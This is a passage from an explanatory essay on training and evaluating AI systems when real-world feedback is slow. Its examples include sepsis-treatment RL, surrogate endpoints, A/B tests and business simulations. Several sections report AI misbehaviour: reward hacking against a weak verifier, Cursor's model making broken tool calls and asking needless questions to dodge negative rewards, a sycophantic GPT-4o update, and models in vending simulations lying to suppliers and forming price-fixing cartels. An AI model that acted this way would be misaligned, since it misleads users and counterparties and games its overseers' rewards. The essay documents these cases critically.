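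The developer needs some information from outside the verifier, and gets it from *audits*, which check whether accepted answers are really correct. The method calculates an update that makes the audited errors less likely, then removes any part of it that would change the overall acceptance rate. Any probability taken away from accepted errors therefore goes to correct answers. Accepted errors provably become rarer and correct answers more common if this correction is stronger than the reward's push towards errors and the audits cover all the accepted errors the model makes.

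To test this, they trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After ordinary RL, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

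The experiment made the error unusually easy to learn, because every prompt contained the hint and the team had first trained the model on examples that included copying the hint. The audits were also instant and always correct. If each audit were a laboratory experiment, checking a quarter of the accepted answers could still take up to a quarter as many experiments as testing every answer.

### Where to spend the real experiments

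Real results are more useful if the developer also uses them to correct the predictor. Yang and colleagues ran about 10% of the groups of attempts for real and used the results to rescale the predicted scores. They also gave the real results more weight in training when the predictions became less accurate. Training was three to four times as fast as with real runs alone, and the trained models did at least as well. But this rescaling can't reverse the order of two proposals, so it doesn't help when the predictor scores the worse one higher.

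Adding results to the predictor's records can change the order, and Lin and colleagues needed far fewer real runs. Their three checks covered only about 0.4% of the proposals used in training. They also compared different ways of choosing the 100 extra runs:

| How the team chose the 100 extra runs | Average gain, ordinary models |
|---|---|
| The current proposals with the highest predicted gains | 17.06 |
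| Random experiments, added before training | 14.76 |
| Random current proposals | 10.84 |

Training is about to make the highest-rated proposals more common, so errors in their ratings do the most damage. With random checks, the first batch didn't include the harmful NanoChat change, so the world model kept rewarding it until the second batch, after step 40. The proposer took time to respond to the correction, and the change's share of NanoChat proposals peaked at 80% at step 48.

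A single real result can also mislead the world model. One of the random checks tested a change to how OLMo models combine information from different tokens, and the change happened to improve results on that task. The world model then began to reward the change, which eventually made up 53% of the proposals on the OLMo test tasks, even though it made the models worse there on average. Testing a surprisingly successful change on a second task before adding the result to the records would reduce this risk.

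Checking only the highest-rated proposals can expose bad designs that the predictor overrates, but good designs that it underrates may never be tested, because training makes the model less likely to propose them. A developer could reserve a few experiments for low-rated designs, although the poor result from random checks suggests keeping that share small.

The checks take far less time than waiting for every result. The proposer in this experiment wrote its proposals in 12 batches. If each test took 21 days, like the protein tests at Twist, waiting for every batch would take about 36 weeks, even if the laboratory could test thousands of proposals at once. Three checks would take nine weeks. The developer would need to schedule the checks early enough to catch an error before the model had based most of its proposals on it.

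## Medicine: late outcomes and untried treatments

Hospitals store the outcomes of millions of past patients, so a developer of medical AI may not need a simulator or a new experiment. How much those records help depends on the question. Suppose a model is given a patient's lung scan. A biopsy shows within days whether a shadow on the scan is cancer. A prediction of whether the patient will be alive in six months takes six months to check. Finding out whether surgery would be better than radiotherapy can take years, and even then it requires a comparison with the treatment the patient didn't get.

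Old records can mark the first two answers immediately. The developer hides everything dated after the scan, as in backtesting a forecaster, and compares the model's answer with the biopsy result or the date of death. The model's opinion can't have influenced either. (Biopsy records have a gap, though. Doctors mostly order biopsies when a scan already looks suspicious, so cancers that everyone missed are under-represented.)

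A patient's record can't be used to grade the choice of treatment in this way, because it doesn't show how the patient would have done with a different treatment, such as radiotherapy instead of surgery.

Comparing patients who had different treatments doesn't solve the problem, because doctors choose treatments partly by how sick the patient is. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death by a fifth, from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 8% in mild ones. If doctors give it to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, severe cases make up a larger share of the treated patients than of the untreated, which can make the drug look harmful.

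| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 360 of 900 died | 8 of 100 died | 36.8% died |
| Untreated | 50 of 100 died | 90 of 900 died | 14.0% died |

The drug helps both groups, but when the groups are combined, treated patients die more than two and a half times as often as untreated patients. A model trained on the combined totals would learn to withhold the drug.

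### Estimating a new policy from old records

*Inverse-propensity weighting* corrects this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition. Let x_i be what the record shows about patient i, a_i the treatment given and r_i the outcome. Let b(a | x) be the probability that doctors give treatment a to such a patient (the *propensity*), and π(a | x) the probability that the new policy would. The estimated value of the new policy over N patients is

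V(π) = (1/N) Σ r_i × π(a_i | x_i) / b(a_i | x_i).

To estimate deaths if every patient got the drug, we count each treated severe case 1/0.9 times, each treated mild case 1/0.1 times, and untreated patients not at all. That gives 360/0.9 + 8/0.1 = 480 deaths among 2,000 patients, or 24%. The same calculation for treating nobody gives 600 deaths, or 30%, so the drug's benefit reappears. RL researchers apply the same correction to stale rollouts, where an older model chose the actions, as doctors chose the treatments here.

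It relies on three assumptions:

- *No hidden causes.* The record must include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. If doctors judged severity partly by how ill a patient looked, and nobody wrote that down, the weights can't correct for it.
- *Overlap.* Doctors must sometimes have given similar patients each treatment that the new policy would choose. If they never treated mild cases, no amount of reweighting would show what the drug does for them.
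- *Accurate propensities.* Developers usually have to estimate b from the same records. Estimating 5% when the truth is 10% doubles a patient's weight.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistical test can confirm the first assumption. Developers have to rely on clinicians' judgement of what matters.

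The method also quickly becomes less reliable as the number of treatment decisions grows, because each patient's weight is the product of the ratios for every decision. Suppose the new policy always picks one treatment, and doctors happen to pick the same one half the time. After ten decisions, only one record in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 follows the new policy throughout. An archive of 20,000 patients would contain about 20 such records, and one extra death among them would raise the estimated death rate by five percentage points.

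Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with *sepsis*, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. They trained a policy to choose treatments every four hours and tested it on 3,855 of the patients. On average, only 25 had received the policy's choices throughout. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

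Under one of the weighted estimates, the best policy appeared to be never giving the treatments. The only records that matched this policy came from patients who were less ill to begin with and never needed the treatments.

Another approach is to fit a model of how patients respond and test the new policy on it. This gives steadier estimates, but they can be far too optimistic. On the scale Gottesman and colleagues used, a score of about 50 already meant nobody died, but their model estimated about 70 for the learned policy.

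### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) made the best-known attempt to learn treatments from records, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Doctors treat the dangerously low blood pressure of severe sepsis with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. The researchers used RL on intensive-care records to choose doses of both. Their AI Clinician sorted patients into 750 states and picked one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. Its reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

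Komorowski and colleagues reported that the AI's choices had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors'. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the AI's recommendations.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the published results, giving no drugs also beat the doctors in most of the 500 repetitions. They rebuilt the system from its description, using 5,366 patients. For one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours, their version advised no treatment. (It was not an exact copy, since they didn't have the original code and used one-hour steps.)

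They attributed this to difficult cases dropping out of the estimate. Some very ill patients die despite good care, and those deaths count against the doctors. If the AI would have treated such a patient differently, the estimate gives that patient almost no weight, so the death barely counts against the AI. A policy can therefore improve its score by disagreeing with doctors about the patients most likely to die.

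The AI Clinician team replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the records contain little evidence where the two policies differ, but argued that this is true whichever policy was right, and saw no sign that the lack of evidence favoured the AI. They also acknowledged that evaluating a policy from records of treatment under another policy is very difficult.

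The finding about matching doses is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on their own policy and also found the lowest mortality where doses matched. But they found a similar pattern for a policy that chose at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to match the survivors' doses. Three of the five researchers who developed the AI Clinician had co-written Gottesman's paper, and they also helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019).

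A later paper on the same records, *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), points out that doctors often stop vasopressors because the patient is dying and the goal has changed to comfort, rather than because the patient has recovered. The records don't label these cases, so a model that imitates the doctors could learn to withdraw the drugs from patients with failing blood pressure whom treatment might have saved.

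The next step for the AI Clinician was a study in which intensive-care doctors would evaluate its advice on current patients. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the study's registry entry, describes an observational study of 64 participants that was due to finish in June 2023, and lists its status as unknown. An observational study that small couldn't have shown whether the advice saves lives.

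### When randomised trials tested similar advice

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, according to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*. Randomised trials have since tested this general approach. One of them, ARISE FLUIDS, compared restricted fluids and early vasopressors with larger volumes of fluid (appraised in Morgenstern, 2026, *ARISE FLUIDS*). Clinicians commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, apparently about this trial, say there was no difference in deaths at 90 days.

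*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used RL on the records of 3,608 patients to learn when to start vasopressin, a drug that doctors add when the usual first vasopressor, norepinephrine, isn't enough. The study then checked the learned rule against the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of these patients would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who did. They would also have started it at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule.

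This study was more careful than the AI Clinician's. The team tested the rule on three outside datasets and calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result. It would need to be linked by a factor of about 1.46 to both following the rule and dying, which is not a very strong link. The association also lost statistical significance when the team used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps. Kalimouttou and colleagues wrote that bedside use would require randomised trials.

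*Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (Quotidiano Sanità, October 2026) reported that a study of 3,959 patients at 13 US hospitals had found no benefit from starting vasopressin earlier. The study was probably VASSPR. According to PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*, hospitals in that trial alternated monthly, in random order, between adding vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 and waiting until 0.4. The doses in the RL study fall between these thresholds.

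The trial didn't test the RL rule itself, which also uses organ function, blood chemistry and the time since shock began. Doctors could also depart from their hospital's assigned strategy, which would shrink any difference between the groups. The rule might still identify patients who benefit from an early start, but the trial makes it less likely that earlier vasopressin explains the lower mortality in the records. Doctors who started it early may have been more attentive in other ways, a possibility that Kalimouttou and colleagues had raised.

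Learning from these records is even harder with language models. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, point out that training would have to use one late outcome to assign credit to every decision in a patient's stay and every token expressing it. They therefore train the language model only to imitate doctors' choices among 25 dose combinations. It suggests several options, and a separate model, trained on outcomes, picks the best. Suggesting only a few options keeps the policy near normal practice, where the records contain more evidence. The policy scored above the doctors on two estimates, but both came from old records.

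### Early measures and the CAST trial

Developers can shorten the wait by rewarding an early sign of recovery, such as normal blood pressure, instead of survival. Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician for leaving out such rewards, since vasopressors act on blood pressure within minutes. Kalimouttou and colleagues used a reward that combined mortality with blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and *lactate*, a blood chemical that rises when tissues lack oxygen. But the developer has to decide how much each part counts. When the team weighted all five equally, following the rule was no longer significantly associated with survival.

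In drug trials, a surrogate measure of this kind is called a *surrogate endpoint*. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic warning against trusting one. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, believing they would save lives.

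CAST admitted patients whose extra heartbeats a drug had suppressed in a preliminary phase, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. According to the trial's 1991 report, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. An RL system rewarded for suppressing extra heartbeats would have learned to prescribe these drugs because they increased its reward, even though they also increased deaths.

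The statistician Ross Prentice had published a criterion for a valid surrogate in 1989. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Apart from requiring that the treatment affects S and that S predicts T, the criterion demands that

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

In words, once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction of the outcome. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate. This condition failed in CAST, where extra beats did predict death, but the drugs could also trigger fatal heart rhythms, a harm that counting extra beats didn't capture.

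A surrogate must therefore do more than correlate with the outcome. Checking the criterion requires trials that measured both, so researchers have to wait for the late outcome at least once. A surrogate that works for one drug can also fail for another that acts on the body differently. A *surrogate index*, which combines several early measures, is valid only if a similar condition holds for the whole set.

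### Rewards based on physicians' judgement

Some developers base the reward on clinicians' assessments of a case. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) derives a reward from clinical notes, because outcomes are sparse and late, and numerical records miss much of how a patient responded.

Medical chatbots are usually scored against a rubric instead of patient outcomes. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion adds or subtracts points. A rubric for a message about chest pain might award 8 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and deduct 5 for suggesting a drug without asking about allergies. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

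HealthBench is a test, but the same kind of marking can supply rewards for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), researchers at Scale AI had a language model write criteria from reference answers, then used the criteria to train a small model with GRPO, which improved its HealthBench score. Marking takes seconds and covers questions that will never have an outcome to check. But it rewards answers that physicians would approve of, whether or not the patient recovers.

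A study in Nigeria shows that ratings of written care plans can differ from assessments made by examining the patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after seeing a language model's comments. Academic physicians who later read the notes, without knowing which version was which, preferred the assisted plans. But physicians at the clinics, who examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment, and laboratory tests showed no significant rise in the detection of the conditions tested. Like a grader using a rubric, the academic physicians could judge only what was written.

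### What AI advice has done for patients

Studies of AI advice in real clinics have found improvements in clinicians' work more often than in patients' health. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya, where a language model reviewed clinicians' decisions. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors, including 32% fewer in taking the patient's history, but the study detected no significant difference in patient-reported outcomes.

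Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a randomised trial in the same network of clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial assigned 103 of them to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher.

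The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The team's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% requires about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as the trial had. The true requirement is higher because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. When most patients recover anyway, each outcome is only weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

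Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The tool issued a red alert when it classified a decision as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases and partly in another 57.3%. A developer who used patient outcomes as the reward would therefore often be grading the clinician's decision rather than the model's recommendation.

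Other kinds of decision support have done better. GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a randomised trial in China, tested a system that helps hospitals manage strokes and prevent further ones. The researchers concluded that the system improves care and prognosis, according to BMJ Group. Stroke patients have a high risk of another stroke, and there are proven ways to reduce it. Better adherence to guidelines can therefore improve their outcomes more than it could in a clinic where 98% of patients recover.

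Few systems have learned from live patient outcomes. Such learning is easiest when the treatment is harmless enough to vary freely. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* tested software that learned which type of message to send each person and when, comparing it with random messages and with simple requests to report one's mood. Depression scores fell by an average of 25% across all the groups, and the reinforcement learning group did no better overall. Without the comparison groups, the researchers could easily have credited the algorithm with the whole improvement.

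### Where the years go in a drug trial

A randomised trial supplies the missing comparison, but most of the time it takes goes to recruiting patients and publishing the results rather than waiting for patients to respond. In the Kenyan trial, each outcome took 14 days, while enrolment took 12 weeks and the journal then took 24 weeks to accept the paper. VASSPR measured deaths after 28 days but was planned to take 18 months for 2,050 patients. With ten times as many hospitals enrolling at the same rate, recruitment would take less than two months, and the unchanged 28-day wait would make up about a third of the total.

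New drugs go through several such trials in sequence. IQVIA reported a median of ten years for clinical development in 2025. Recruitment would take roughly four of those years if three trials each took the median 16 months to enrol. Review would take up to another year, since the US Food and Drug Administration aims to review a standard application for a new drug within ten months, or six if it has priority, after a 60-day initial check. The other five years or so include treatment and follow-up, which depend on the disease, as well as planning, analysis and the gaps between trials.

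For some diseases, the biological part of the wait is short. The companies Nimbus and Schrödinger used physics simulations and machine learning to help discover zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that is among the furthest along of such drugs. Its final-stage trials began in late 2023 and assessed patients' skin after 16 weeks. In December 2025, about two years after the trials began, the drug's owner, Takeda, reported that they had succeeded, and designing the drug faster would not have shortened those two years.

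AI played a larger part in the discovery of rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that gradually scars the lungs. It helped to find both the biological target and the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with a placebo. But each group had only about 18 patients, and lung capacity is a surrogate endpoint. A larger and much longer trial is needed to find out whether the drug extends patients' lives.

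## Business decisions: slow results that cannot be repeated

Companies can run randomised trials too, and large websites run far more of them than hospitals do. In an *A/B test*, an online shop shows a new page design to a random half of its visitors and the old one to the rest, then compares purchases. A/B tests suit small choices that a company makes repeatedly, such as prices, page layouts and search rankings, but not a merger or a new factory, which a company decides on only once and for the whole business.

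Companies can sometimes break a large decision into smaller ones. A supermarket chain considering home delivery could first offer it in 20 towns picked at random from 40. But with so few towns, only a very large effect would stand out from the ordinary differences between them.

### How many decisions it takes to learn one thing

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a simple formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

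n ≈ 16σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With that many cases, a test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI adviser raises the share of its decisions that turn out well from 50% to 52%. For a yes/no outcome near 50%, σ² is 0.25, so the company needs n = 16 × 0.25 / 0.02² = 10,000 decisions with the adviser and another 10,000 without. At ten large decisions a year, that would take 2,000 years. If the adviser raised the success rate to 70%, the company would need about 100 decisions in each group, or 20 years in total.

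So a company's own large decisions aren't enough to judge an adviser, let alone train one. It could add records from other companies, which together have made thousands of mergers. But companies choose mergers for reasons the records leave out, so these records have the same weakness as hospital records of treatments.

Companies can test small decisions in large numbers. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Each experiment may need a great many users, though, because most changes make very little difference. At Airbnb, the average successful change to search raised bookings by only 0.3%. If 7.19% of visitors click on something, detecting a 2% relative improvement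 in that rate takes about 516,000 users per version.

Smaller tests often produce impressive results that turn out to be wrong. One journal article, using data from 919 visits, reported that rounding the corners of web buttons raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with roughly two to three million users each. The measured gains ranged from 0.16% to 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

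A statistically significant result from a small test can still be due to luck. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) discusses a test in which 12 of 75 visitors to a new page did what the site wanted, compared with 3 of 82 on the old one, a 337% improvement with a p-value of 0.009. But a test that small had only about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic improvement. Even if a third of the changes companies test really work, a significant gain from such a test has a 63% chance of being false. A model trained on an archive of small winning tests would therefore learn mostly from false results.

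### Predicting the late result from early ones

Large tests don't remove the delay. Most last between three days and three months, but companies care about whether customers stay for years. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to estimate long-term effects from early measures, much as doctors use surrogate endpoints.

The method needs two sets of data. The old records contain early measures S, the late outcome Y and background characteristics X, but needn't show who received the new treatment. The new experiment shows who received it, along with S and X, but Y is still years away. The analyst first uses the old records to estimate the *surrogate index*,

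μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average late outcome for people with those early measures and characteristics. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the new experiment. With random assignment, the estimated effect is

average of μ(S, X) in the treated group − average of μ(S, X) in the control group.

For example, suppose a shop's old records show that customers spent $5 more over the year for each extra visit they made in the first month, and another $0.50 for each extra dollar they spent in that month. If a new design raises first-month visits by 0.4 and first-month spending by $2 per customer, the estimated gain over the year is 5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 2 = $3 per customer.

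The estimate is right only if three conditions hold. First, the experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. Second, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measures, as Prentice's criterion requires of a surrogate endpoint. Third, the early measures must relate to the late outcome in the same way in the old records as in the experiment, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*.

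They tested the method on data from a randomised trial of a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. The trial had followed people for nine years, and in Riverside county the programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. The team set that result aside and tried to recover it from Riverside's early data, using data on 13,725 people in three other places as the old records. The table also shows the estimate from assuming that the early effect would last.

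| Early data used | Early effect taken at face value | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 quarters | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came close to the nine-year result, while the early effect was nearly double that result. But with less than a year of data, the index was far too low, and nobody could have known that a year and a half was enough without the nine-year result for comparison.

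Because the team had the full data, it could also check the assumptions. At six quarters, the early measures seemed to account for the whole effect. The comparability assumption failed, perhaps because Riverside pushed people to take any job while the other sites put more weight on training. The index still gave a good answer, which may have been partly luck. Without assuming comparability, the same six quarters of data were consistent with anything from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 19.4.

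### How the index goes wrong

Later tests found errors in both directions. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) applied the method to nine long trials of treatments such as cash grants and deworming in poorer countries. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. They attribute this partly to missing measures. For example, if a grant also improves children's social skills and nobody records those, the index leaves out that part of the benefit. The estimates also had standard errors about half the size of those for the real long-term results, so a user could easily be too confident in a slightly wrong number.

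In business, the index may instead exaggerate what a new treatment will achieve. This can happen because, as *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out, companies keep investing in their customers. If customers who started well later received discounts and extra support, the spending that those discounts produced looks in the old records like a result of the customers' early behaviour.

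Hidden causes can also bias the index. A motivated person is more likely both to find work quickly and to keep it, so part of what the index counts as an effect of the early job is due to motivation. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) corrects for this with extra measurements that reflect the hidden cause, such as test scores from before the training. On data from Job Corps, an American training programme, the corrected index matched the experimental results where the ordinary index was biased. It still fails if the treatment affects the outcome by a route that no early measure captures.

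A hidden cause can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this could happen to a subscription service. If a change leads 90 loyal subscribers to watch two more hours each and ten wavering subscribers to watch one hour less, average viewing rises by 1.7 hours, even though the ten wavering subscribers then cancel.

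The best evidence from a real company is more encouraging. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared an index based on 14 days of data from Netflix tests with the results measured after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so always answering "no difference" would have been right that often. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which guarantees some agreement.

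The index found 65% of the changes that the 63-day results showed were worth launching, and 79% of its picks were right. It never picked a change that turned out to be significantly harmful. Netflix would need about 1 / 0.65 = 1.54 times as many tests to make up for the improvements the index missed, and it could run up to four times as many if each test took two weeks. A quicker but less accurate measure can therefore be the better choice for a company with plenty of ideas to test.

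A company can also use an index as the goal when it trains a policy. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for choosing which customers to treat. A policy trained on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. A policy trained on the index did about as well as one trained on the actual long-term outcomes, according to Sigerson and colleagues, although that comparison was too small to rule out a real difference.

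The workshop's participants mostly preferred the early version of the outcome itself, which is simpler, because managers distrust an index that nobody can explain. They also agreed that a company can't validate any such measure without running at least a few long experiments, and that many companies have run too few.

### Training on what users do next

Software companies can also train on their customers' immediate reactions. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model this way. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards and updates the model's weights. It can release a new version every five hours, which would allow more than 1,700 cycles a year.

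daily.dev, summarising the company's post, reports that users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also learned to cheat. It made broken tool calls, which spared it negative rewards, and put off making edits by asking unnecessary questions.

Users' immediate reactions don't reflect anything they notice later. A programmer may keep an edit that contains a security hole, and the model is rewarded months before anyone finds it. Users can also like things that are bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of its release because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later wrote that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, and that users in its A/B tests had seemed to like the update.

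Sigerson and colleagues collected cases in which the early result pointed the wrong way:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent users only the relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook switched off some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group | Most measures of activity were up after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
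| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the comparison group after three months |

The participants thought such reversals were rare and that publications exaggerate them because they make better stories. But they named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions, and developers hope to improve quality when they train a chatbot or a recommendation system. They also admitted that systematic evidence is scarce, because few companies run tests long enough to see a reversal.

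Training can also break the link between an early signal and the long-term result it used to predict. Suppose customers who come back after seven days tend to stay for good. A company could send everyone a reminder every seven days, and more people would come back on the day, but they would be responding to the reminder, so their return would no longer predict that they will stay. RL would be good at finding tricks like this.

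### Simulated and real shops

In a simulated business, a year passes as fast as the model can act, and the developer can restart the simulation to see how another strategy would have done. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the best-known example, made by the company Andon Labs. A model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and its score is the average over five runs. Andon Labs calculates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year.

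In August 2026 Andon Labs published results from a version in which three models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition holds down profits, so this balance can't be compared with the $63,000. The models also discussed fixing prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

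Vending-Bench is a test, but similar simulations could supply rewards for training, and a reward based only on money would be dangerous. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In the company's other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. RL on profit would make such conduct more common wherever it increased profit. A real company might be fined years later, but a simulation includes fines only if somebody has programmed them in.

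Decisions in a real shop have real consequences, but nobody can restart the shop to try again. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It found suppliers competently, but it lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks.

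The Decoder reports that Claudius got newer models, new tools and more locations between the phases. Anthropic can't tell from the shop's accounts how much each change contributed, because it would have to run the same months again with only one change made. Results from one shop also may not carry over to another. According to Futurism, a similar pair of agents running a kiosk in a newspaper's office with $1,000 spent the money on things like a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

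Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger shops. One agent, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and accepted a loss on one event in exchange for exposure, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence. That may have been a good decision, but a reward based on the event's profit would penalize it, and a reward based on the year's profit would also depend on hundreds of other decisions.

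### Quick results can teach slowly

A trader can see a profit or loss within seconds, but chance dominates the results. Suppose a trader makes even-money bets and wins 51% of them. The average gain is 0.02 of the stake, with a standard deviation of about one stake, so it takes about (1.96 / 0.02)² = 9,604 bets before a measured edge of that size is clearly above zero. At one bet per trading day, that is 38 years. A firm that could make 1,000 independent bets a day would need ten days.

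Checking the price more often doesn't help the slower trader, who still has only one bet a day to learn from. In 38 years, other traders would probably have found the same pattern and removed the profit.

People have the same trouble learning from such results. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as firefighters, whose hunches are often good. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for the available clues to predict what will happen, and that the expert must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts don't, however confident they feel. People can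 still develop good intuition where luck plays a large part, as in poker, because the odds are stable and a player can play thousands of hands.

Unlike a card player, an executive deciding on mergers does not get thousands of tries with stable odds. The results, when they arrive, can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor known for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing hands in between, and so infected the patients who later seemed to confirm the diagnosis. Similarly, a manager who gives the best staff and the largest advertising budget to the product they expect to succeed will often make that prediction come true, and a model trained on the company's records would be rewarded for agreeing with the manager.

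## Is slow feedback a fixed limit on training speed?

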